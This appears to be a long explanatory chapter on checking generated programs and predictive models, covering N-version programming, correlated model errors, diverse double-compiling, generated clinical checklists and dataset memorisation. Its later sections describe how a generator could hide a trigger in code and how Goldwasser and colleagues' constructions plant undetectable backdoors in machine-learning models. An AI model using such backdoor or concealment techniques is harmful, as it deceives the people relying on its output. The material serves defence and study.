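Some reasonable requirements can't be proved for every input. A user might want a compressor that makes every file smaller, but there are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. At least two files would compress to the same file, and no decompressor could recover both. The user can still prove that compression loses nothing, but has to measure how much space it saves on typical files.

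Other specifications depend on a choice between values. De Moura gives medical devices and voting systems as examples, and says a formal specification doesn't settle who decides what "correct" means, but does let others examine the decision.

A partial specification is often practical when a complete one isn't. The requirement that `unpack` changes nothing outside its folder takes one sentence, applies to every archive, and rules out the most damaging error. The developer can prove it without describing every feature of the zip format, then test the features the proof doesn't cover.

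## Generating the artifact again and comparing the versions

Most generated programs will never be proved correct, and testers often have no independent source of right answers. An easier check is to ask a second generator to write the program from the same specification, run both versions on the same inputs, and examine every case where they differ. A difference usually means that at least one version is wrong. If the versions agree, both may be right or both may have made the same mistake, so the value of the check depends on how often separate versions make the same mistake.

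### Voting and comparing

The idea comes from systems that have to keep working when a part breaks. If one of three identical computers develops a fault, the other two can outvote it, but if all three run the same program, they all have its bugs. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write the program from one specification. The N versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, adds rules that keep the teams isolated and requirements meant to make their programs differ.

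A disagreement between two versions reveals a problem, even though there is no majority to show which version is right. The Airbus A310 has two programs that control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew uses backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg similarly turned red when two programs disagreed. This works only if the system has a safe fallback.

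*Differential testing* makes the same comparison before anyone relies on the program. To check `unpack`, a tester could ask an unrelated model for a second version, run both on thousands of archives, each in its own sealed copy of the disk, and compare everything on the two disks afterwards. The tester has to work out the correct result from the specification only when the disks differ. Some programs have more than one acceptable output. Two correct compressors can produce different files from the same data, for example, so the tester has to compare the decompressed results.

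N-version programming used to cost about N times as much as writing one program, which largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with the technique again.

### Why separate versions fail together

Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs will usually both fail on more than 1 input in 10,000, the figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why this happens even when the programs are written by teams that never communicate.

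Imagine all the programs that a generator, or a population of programmers, might write from one specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from these fails on the input x. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that people will use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second, the variance, measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The formula therefore predicts *coincident failures*, in which separately produced versions fail on the same input, even if their authors had no contact and copied nothing from each other.

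The table shows three cases in which the average program fails on 1% of inputs. The last column is for yes-or-no outputs, where two wrong versions always give the same wrong answer.

| Where failures occur | Two versions fail together | A vote of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every input | 1 input in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 50% chance on 2% of inputs | 1 input in 200 | 1% |
| 90% chance on 1.1% of inputs | 1 input in 111 | 1.08% |

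In the middle row, each version independently has a ½ chance of failing on each hard input. The chance that at least two of three fail is 3 × ½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ × ½ = ½, so the vote is wrong on half of the 2%, the same as a single version. When most versions fail on the hard inputs, voting is slightly worse than using a single version. If outputs can take more than two values, wrong versions may give different answers and leave the vote without a majority, which is at least a warning.

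In the middle row, stopping when versions disagree gives fewer wrong answers than voting. Two versions give the same wrong answer on 0.5% of inputs, half the error rate of one version, and three versions do so on 0.25%. However, a two-version system stops on 1% of inputs. Differential testing also benefits, because two versions disagree on about half of the hard inputs in the test set. It fails when nearly all versions make the same mistake, because they then rarely disagree.

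Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that people deliberately produce by different methods. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has a 50% failure rate on 2% of inputs and never fails on the rest, and the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. Two versions, one from each method, would then never fail on the same input, which is better than if their failures were independent. The theory doesn't predict which real differences between authors would have this effect.

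### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for the same small part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every program so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

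Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Programs from different universities often failed together too.

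About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One condition tests whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed none of the shared faults on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is an assumption of the Eckhardt and Lee model.

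Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. The published rates imply that a group of three would have failed on about one in a million if failures had been independent.

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process on a small class assignment, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own later experiment, paid programmers working in pairs wrote six versions in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

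Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults doesn't measure coincident failures. Some of their students' programs had failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. They also pointed out that the critics had published no statistical test of independence, and that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, tested for independence and also rejected it. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the study's team.

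One small program written by students can't represent all software, as the critics said and as Knight and Leveson acknowledged in their original paper. But nobody showed that a more rigorous process would have made the failures independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that flight control requires. Multiplying the failure rates of three ordinary programs to claim a rate of one in a billion therefore relies on an assumption that tests can't confirm.

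### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI authors. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, covering five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each combination had one attempt, and 48 of the 69 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Each of these 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

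| Measure | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | About 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |
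| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of about 17 for the students but only three for the agents, even though the agents looked more independent by the count of coincident failures. That count exceeded the prediction by a factor of less than four among the agents and ten among the students. The two results differ because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which many fail. No input caused more than eight of the students' 27 programs to fail. The agents' results fit a pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that pattern, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would contain at least two of the 18, and those groups alone would contribute 131 failures to the average across all groups.

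Those 419 inputs come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the allowed radius is 8, these agents' programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

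Ron and colleagues say that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification, but this one doesn't seem to, because the question about the circle has only one correct answer. They did find an ambiguity elsewhere, where the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle. These give different answers in close cases once the program rounds its numbers, and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

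Using a different agent system or language did little to prevent shared mistakes. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agent systems, and 81 of 146 pairs (55%) in different languages.

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did reduce failures in the worst case, from 10,469 for the worst single program to 419 for the worst group of three. But none of the 11 accepted programs written by Codex failed, so a developer who had chosen Codex would have done better than the average group of three. To choose it for that reason, the developer would have needed the million tests and a reference program to check the results. The experiment also covers only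 one small program, with a single attempt per combination.

### Which differences between authors help

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems instead of one. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, then ran the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

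If program i fails F_i of T tests and program j fails F_j, the two would be expected to share F_iF_j/T failures by chance. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and 71.8% did on edge cases.

When the researchers simulated votes, average reliability (the chance of passing every test for a problem) rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They also compared this improvement with what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

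| Groups of three programs | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% of the possible gain | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the prompt barely helps, even when it asks for an unconventional solution. Changing the language helps a little, and changing the model helps most. Adding more versions from one model doesn't help, since five achieved 24% of the possible gain and three achieved 27%. The paper also reports that only about 68% of the accepted programs passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with its exact reliability figures, so the ranking of these changes is more dependable than the size of the gain.

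No group beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The models in the study are small or old by late 2026 standards, and the researchers left out problems that almost all or almost none of the earlier programs had solved. Stronger models would fail less often, but the study can't show whether their remaining failures would overlap more or less.

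Programs with different failure patterns can still share an error in reasoning. In one problem about whether equal values on a grid connect, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different failure patterns, but most used totals such as the size of the grid instead of looking at where the values were. A tester who counted each pattern as a separate approach would overestimate how many approaches the programs used.

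*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by the randomness of a learning procedure from errors caused by gaps in its data. Running the procedure again can correct the first kind. But if the training data contains no example of some rare case, every run may get it wrong, and only more data will reliably help. The theorems concern simple classifiers, not coding agents, but the distinction also helps explain why repeated attempts by one coding model bring so little. Comparing several attempts will reveal a missing path check if the model includes the check in half of them, but not if it always leaves the check out.

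### Shared errors or hard questions

Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from unrelated developers.

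That last result seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models had more distinctive failures on contest problems, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail on the same tests. The studies also used different models and tasks, so neither settles whether failures in generated code will overlap more as models improve.

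In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan objected that such findings depend on how much agreement the analyst expects by chance. Two models that answer easy questions correctly and hard ones wrongly will agree often, even if nothing else connects them. They reanalysed two collections of multiple-choice answers with a statistical model from psychological testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

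Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real correlation between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, because the method classed the questions they all missed as hard. The correlation appeared when the researchers added models from other companies, which answered some of those questions correctly. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can make any pattern of answers look independent.

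This objection also applies to the programming studies. Knight and Leveson's statistical test, which Ron and colleagues reused, assumes that every input is equally hard. Rejecting independence therefore doesn't show whether the programmers shared bad habits or some inputs were harder for everyone. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately, which removes only part of the problem.

A coincident failure defeats a vote whatever its cause. In the Eckhardt and Lee formula, versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The cause does matter when choosing a second generator. If an input is hard for every model, switching models won't help, but if the coincidence comes from similar training, a differently trained model might. The extra gain from mixing models suggests that at least some of the coincidence is specific to each model.

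It may be possible to pick less similar models in advance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well each pair's answers compressed together. Pairs with more compressible structure in common also tended to share more wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 between difference and shared errors), and even the least similar models shared more errors than chance predicts. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers did not identify the pairs with fewer shared errors. Nobody has yet shown that the compression measure works for choosing models to write code.

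### Flaws that someone hid on purpose

Comparing versions from two generators is a good check for mistakes if the generators tend to make different ones. It is weaker if a developer rewards the generators for agreeing, because the easiest way to agree is to produce the most common answer, whether or not it's right. A second version from the same generator offers little protection against deliberate concealment, because the generator can hide the same flaw in both.

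A second version by an unrelated generator is unlikely to contain the same hidden trigger. Differential testing would still miss the version of `unpack` that misbehaves on one twenty-letter file name, because no test archive would contain the name. But if both versions run every time someone uses the program, their outputs will differ when the attacker sends an archive containing that name. The operator has to run each version in isolation and keep its files out of the real folder until the comparison is complete, or the damage will be done before the difference is detected.

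In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a hidden flaw that would persist each time the same tool regenerated a program. He explained how to make two alterations to a C compiler, the program that turns C source code into an executable. The first made the Unix login program accept a secret password whenever the compiler compiled it. The second added both alterations to any new copy of the C compiler that the altered compiler produced. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source code. Readers of the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

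David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling* and described it fully in a 2009 dissertation. To check a suspect compiler, the tester needs its source code and a second compiler from an unrelated author.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program will contain different machine instructions from the suspect, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
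2. Use that program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler is unaltered and was built by compiling its own source, it should match the result of the second step exactly, because compilers built from the same source produced both. If it contains Thompson's alterations, the result of the second step will lack them and the files will differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberately planted flaw, which the method exposed.

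The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The second compiler must not contain a trick that adds the same alterations. It may have other bugs, or even other back doors, as long as they don't affect this compilation.
- The tester must have the exact source and settings that produced the suspect compiler.
- Compilation must be deterministic, so that the same source always gives the same bytes. A date stored in the file is enough to cause a false alarm.
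- The computer and the programs that carry out the steps and the comparison must not be compromised in a way that hides the difference.

A match shows that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to review the source for flaws.

Wheeler's method doesn't carry over directly to a language model. A compiler's source code determines its output exactly, but a prompt leaves thousands of choices open, and two trustworthy models will write different programs from the same prompt. A byte-by-byte comparison would therefore reject every pair. Comparing behaviour is the nearest substitute, but it reveals only differences that some input triggers. Developers can still use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that turns the model's reviewed source code into an executable.

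### What every version shares

Versions produced by separate authors, in separate languages or by separate models all start from the same specification. The 1986 specification had already been used in an earlier experiment, and the researchers sent corrections to all the students when a question revealed a general flaw. A request to a coding agent is often a few sentences long, and nobody has corrected it beforehand.

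Two tasks from the Last Secure Code Benchmark show when comparison helps and when it doesn't. In the `mount` task, four agents wrote safe versions and two didn't, so running a safe and an unsafe version on input containing a semicolon would expose the difference. In the LocalAI task, all six agents made the same mistake, although their models came from six companies, so a vote among them would have accepted it.

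Shared instructions can mislead checkers too, as when Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted one false proof because of the same mistake.

Disagreements between versions can help repair a specification. If one version of `unpack` skips a file named `../settings.txt` and another rejects the whole archive, the specification may not cover that case. But if both versions overwrite the same `settings.txt`, the comparison will show no difference.

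## Checking generated rules and predictive models

`unpack` has a right result for every archive, even if nobody has written it down, but two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. Even the best possible rule for predicting which patients will die in hospital is therefore sometimes wrong, so one wrong prediction proves little. The developer has no specification, only a table of past cases and their outcomes, and hopes that future cases will be similar.

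The outcome a model is trained to predict acts as its specification, and it can be a poor measure of what people want. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, although the model didn't use race. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

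### The model proposes and the data decide

A developer can use a language model's medical knowledge without trusting its judgement by letting it suggest rules and accepting only those that pass a test on patient data. AgentScore, the system described in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), works this way. It produces short checklists in which each item is worth one point, and a patient with enough points counts as high-risk.

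AgentScore's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scores higher than one who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a single yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the outcome that the rule flags) and *specificity* (the share of patients without the outcome that the rule doesn't flag). A rule that flags 50% of the patients who died and 30% of those who survived has an AUROC of (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

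The system works in five steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the names of the variables and summary statistics, but no patient records. It proposes rules in a fixed format, such as a cutoff, a range or a ratio of two measurements, over as many as 100 rounds.
2. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data and discards any with an AUROC below 0.6. It also discards rules that flag almost the same patients as a rule already kept.
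3. A second model request rejects rules that make no medical sense. It can't add or change any.
4. A third request picks up to six of the surviving rules. The program scores each combination on validation patients, the model revises its choice over a fixed number of steps, and the program keeps the best-scoring version.
5. The program sets the number of points that counts as high-risk by maximising sensitivity plus specificity.

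A doctor can add up the points on the finished checklist by hand, without a language model. Building a checklist takes about 220 model requests, which cost roughly $1.12 with GPT-5.

The validation patients influence hundreds of choices, so the checklist's score on them is too high. The researchers therefore kept a fifth of the patients out of the whole process in each round of testing. On those patients, AgentScore averaged 0.71 across eight tasks, such as predicting death, long stays and kidney injury. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM, which choose rules by mathematical optimisation, averaged 0.68 and 0.66 when limited to similarly simple scores. The simple checklist was nearly as accurate as logistic regression, which averaged 0.72, and a decision tree, which averaged 0.73. Optimal Checklists, the baseline whose output most resembles AgentScore's, averaged 0.62 but beat AgentScore on three of the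 eight tasks.

When the researchers removed the tests and let the model write a checklist freely, the average fell to 0.59, not far above guessing. The tests also protect against the generator's mistakes, because a rule with no predictive value usually fails them, however convincing its explanation. They offer less protection if the problem is the model's knowledge of the data.

### Systems that show the model individual cases

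*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system that adapts the 1999 rule learner SLIPPER. It replaces SLIPPER's search for each new rule with a request to a language model. In each round, the model receives a sample of up to 100 real, labelled training cases and writes one rule as a Python function. An ordinary program then runs the rule on the whole training set.

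Suppose the rule covers positive cases with a total weight of *p* and negative cases with a total weight of *q*. If the program keeps the rule, it gives it about ½ ln(*p*/*q*) votes. For example, a rule that covers 30% of the weight in positive cases and 10% in negative cases gets 0.55 votes. The program then lowers the weight of the positive cases that the rule covered and raises the weight of the negative ones, so the next sample concentrates on cases the rules still get wrong. To classify a new case, the finished classifier adds up the votes of the rules that apply, plus a fixed starting value.

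Kumar and colleagues held back a quarter of each of eight public datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. With 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER's average error on the held-back cases was 22.5% across the seven larger datasets, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER when both methods used only 100 cases per round. When SLIPPER could search all the training data, it did better than CLIPPER at the largest training size, 2,000 cases. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. With 750 training documents, its average error was 14.8% on five tasks such as spam detection, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, which used only information about which words each document contained.

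Asking the model for a complete classifier in one go produced a higher error rate than asking for one rule at a time (24.8% against 22.4% with 1,200 cases). The surrounding program matters a great deal in both systems, which makes checking easier because it is ordinary code that people can inspect.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a whole Python program and then edits it. The model first receives statistics from the training data and its own notes on what each variable should mean medically. In each later round, it receives examples that the program gets wrong, including any that the previous version got right, and makes a small change. The system keeps every version that runs, picks the one that performs best on a validation set, and only then uses the test set.

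| | AgentScore | CLIPPER | Medical Heuristic Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Variable names and summary statistics | Up to 100 training cases per round | Statistics and misclassified training cases |
| What the model writes | Single rules in a fixed format | One Python rule per round | A whole program, then small edits |
| What decides | Tests on patient data | A score on all training cases | Scores on validation cases |
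| Finished artifact | Up to six one-point rules | A weighted vote, typically of 5 to 14 rules | A Python function |

Xu and colleagues compared their system, Medical Heuristic Learning, with ten others and describe its performance as comparable to the best. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. In their task of predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study, half of the test patients had depression. A rule that flags everyone therefore has a precision of 0.5, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Medical Heuristic Learning had a lower F1, between 0.587 and 0.623.

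The researchers recognise the problem in a competitor, LightGBM, which flagged everyone when trained on 10 cases, and they dismiss its score of 0.667 as a failure. But their own system's high ranking with little data has partly the same cause, because with 10 cases it flagged 71.5% of the healthy patients. With 3,000 cases, their system's accuracy was 56.1%, against 68.8% for LightGBM. It did better on a private set of intensive-care records, where its F1 reached 0.728 and it kept working when one outcome was 50 times as common as the other in training. Comparisons of predictive models should include a rule that gives everyone the same answer, since it is easy to test.

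### Listing every case

A small rule set can be checked by running it on every possible input, which is impossible for most programs. The Python code below, written for illustration, uses six yes-or-no facts to decide whether to admit a patient, so it has 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs.

```python
# Constructed for illustration. Not a medical rule.
from itertools import product

def score(case):
    over75, breathing, pressure, confusion, infection, kidney = case
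    return over75 + breathing + pressure + confusion + (infection and not kidney)

def decisions(case):
    found = set()
    if score(case) <= 1: found.add("home")
    if score(case) >= 3: found.add("admit")
    if case[2]:          found.add("admit")   # low blood pressure
    return found

cases = list(product([0, 1], repeat=6))
contradictions = [c for c in cases if len(decisions(c)) == 2]
gaps = [c for c in cases if not decisions(c)]
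falls = [(c, i) for c in cases for i in range(6)
         if c[i] == 0 and score(c[:i] + (1,) + c[i+1:]) < score(c)]
print(len(contradictions), len(gaps), len(falls))   # prints 3 12 16
```

The three numbers count three kinds of fault:

- In 3 cases the rules contradict each other. A patient whose only problem is low blood pressure scores 1, so one rule sends them home and another admits them.
- In 12 cases no rule applies, because the patient scores 2 and has normal blood pressure.
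- In 16 cases, adding a risk factor lowers the score. A confused 80-year-old with an infection scores 3 and is admitted, but the same patient with kidney disease as well scores 2 and gets no decision.

One repair is to give infection and kidney disease a point each, send patients home if they score 0 or 1 and have normal blood pressure, and admit everyone else. All three counts are then zero. This requires no patient data or oracle, and the result holds whether the generator made mistakes, optimised against the check or hid something. The tester still has to write the checking code and run it on the version people will use.

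The same method works for larger rule sets. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give about a million cases, which a laptop can list in seconds. For rules with simple numerical cutoffs, it is enough to test each cutoff and a value on either side of it. Measurements can also be missing. If each of the six facts can be yes, no or unknown, there are 729 cases, and the tester can check what the rules do with each. In AgentScore, a rule whose input is missing and can't be estimated earns no point, so an untested patient can look healthier than one with a bad test result.

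Real generated checklists have similar faults. One AgentScore checklist predicts death from heart failure and flags patients who score at least three points out of six. It gives one point for a creatinine level between 1.5 and 5.0 (high creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function) and another for a white-cell count between 10 and 20. An emergency patient with a high urea level, a creatinine of 4, a white-cell count of 15, a bicarbonate of 27 and normal chloride scores 4 and is flagged; the last two earn no points. If creatinine rises to 6 and the white-cell count to 25, the score drops to 2 and the patient is no longer flagged. The upper limit on creatinine may reflect something real, such as patients on long-term dialysis, who live with high levels, and a doctor can ask about it only because the rule is visible.

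Reading a checklist can also show that it is simpler than it looks. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis flags patients who score at least two points out of four. It gives one point if lung function is at most 50% of the expected level and another if it is at most 30%, so it flags everyone at or below 30%. This is almost exactly the cutoff doctors already use, though the checklist can also flag patients above 30% through other combinations of points.

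None of this shows that the rules are true. If the generator had written "under 75" instead of "over 75" in the repaired list above, or had given a point for owning a bicycle, the check would still find no contradictions, gaps or falling scores, because it uses no patient data.

### Later patients, other places and smaller groups

Data can show whether a rule predicts anything. But a held-out test result applies only to patients from the same source, so developers also need three other kinds of test.

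One way to check a generated rule is to test it on patients who arrived after the rule was final. This resembles how people will use the rule, and it rules out the common error of using information that was not yet available when the prediction was made. AgentScore's checklist for kidney injury gives a point for high creatinine, and doctors diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine. The outcome in the data is a diagnosis code for the whole hospital stay, so the checklist may partly be detecting injuries that had already happened.

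The second check uses patients from other places. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the developer's figures of 0.76 to 0.83, and it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues ran two such tests. They built a checklist for predicting deaths in intensive care on one hospital's patients and tested it on another's. They also tested the cystic fibrosis checklist, which was built on British patients, on Canadian patients. Both checklists ranked patients better than established medical scores did. But AgentScore's AUROC was only about 0.60 for cystic fibrosis, and in intensive care it was slightly lower than that of Optimal Checklists (0.738 against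 0.759).

AUROC can also hide a serious problem when a rule is used in a different population, because it measures only how well the rule ranks patients. About 4.9% of the British cystic fibrosis cases had the outcome, compared with 32% of the Canadian ones. Suppose a rule flags half of the patients who will die and 20% of those who won't, in both countries. The AUROC would be identical, but about 11% of the flagged patients would die in Britain, compared with 54% in Canada.

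The third kind of test measures errors separately for each group of patients. Leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, as the model that predicted medical costs shows. The model selected in a 2025 study of hypertension left out race and gender and still did worse for some groups. The earlier test for unfair rules, which changes one person's race and compares the answers, can't detect these differences in such a model because race isn't an input.

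Testing a model on separate patient groups takes more data than people expect. If a test set has 1,000 patients, a group makes up 5% of them, and 10% of the group have the outcome, the test includes only five such cases. A model that misses two of the five might miss anywhere from about 5% to 85% of such cases overall. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues didn't test AgentScore's checklists by group, and they call such an audit essential before anyone uses them.

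### When the generator has already seen the data

As with published coding benchmarks, a language model's training data may include a public dataset, even the rows that the tester holds back. It may also include papers about which variables and cutoffs work best on that dataset. Hiding the rows during the experiment, as AgentScore does, can't undo this.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had memorised datasets by giving them the first part of a dataset and asking them to continue. If a model reproduced the next rows word for word, it had memorised them. Models had memorised several popular datasets, and they made better predictions on datasets they had seen in training than on newer ones. Failing to reproduce the rows is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen a dataset, since it can learn the patterns in the data without being able to repeat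 the rows.

Another test is to disguise the data by replacing names with meaningless labels. When Kumar and colleagues did this for the datasets, variables, classes and categories, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The increase is about the size of CLIPPER's advantage over SLIPPER in the comparison above, although the two results come from different training sizes. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's background knowledge. But renaming removes both legitimate knowledge that would help with new patients, such as that a high creatinine level is a bad sign, and any memory of this particular dataset, which would not help.

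Data that the model can't have seen gives a better test of whether its advantage comes from memory. Kumar and colleagues also tried a set of 1,138 economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training had ended. With 750 training abstracts, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9%, against 8.4% for SLIPPER, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on memory, at least for text. Xu and colleagues argue that their models had not trained on two of their three datasets because access to both is restricted. That is plausible but untested.

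A small checklist can store very little, so memorising test answers can distort its measured error rate only to a limited extent. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that their format allows roughly 7.6 × 10¹² rules for a typical task, and therefore at most about 10⁷⁷ six-rule checklists. By a version of the bound for the best of many candidates, even a generator that knew every answer in a test set of 16,000 patients could probably make a checklist's error rate look at most about 7.5 percentage points lower than it is. With 1,000 test patients the limit is 30 points, which gives almost no protection.

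### Models that nobody can read

A trained neural network may have millions of weights, so nobody can list all the cases it handles or read the reasons for its answers. Even thorough testing can fail to expose a backdoor that lets an untrusted supplier choose the model's answer, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

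Their first construction works for any classifier whose inputs are large enough, such as images. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The supplier adds a step that looks for a valid signature hidden in tiny details of the input. If the step finds one, the model gives the supplier's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. With the key, the supplier can change any input imperceptibly and control the result. Someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean version, because that would require forging a signature. The construction assumes only that secure signatures exist, which much of internet security already depends on. Someone who reads the model's code could notice the extra step but couldn't use it without the key.

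The backdoor in the second construction also stays hidden when a buyer inspects all the weights and the training data. The construction applies to random Fourier features, a training method in which the developer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The supplier draws those weights from a secretly skewed distribution that no efficient test can tell from the correct one, assuming that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already base encryption on similar problems. The theorem doesn't cover every way of training a network, and it rules out detection in general only for a buyer who receives the finished model. Because the backdoor depends on the choice of random numbers, a buyer could block it by supplying those numbers and requiring proof that training used them.

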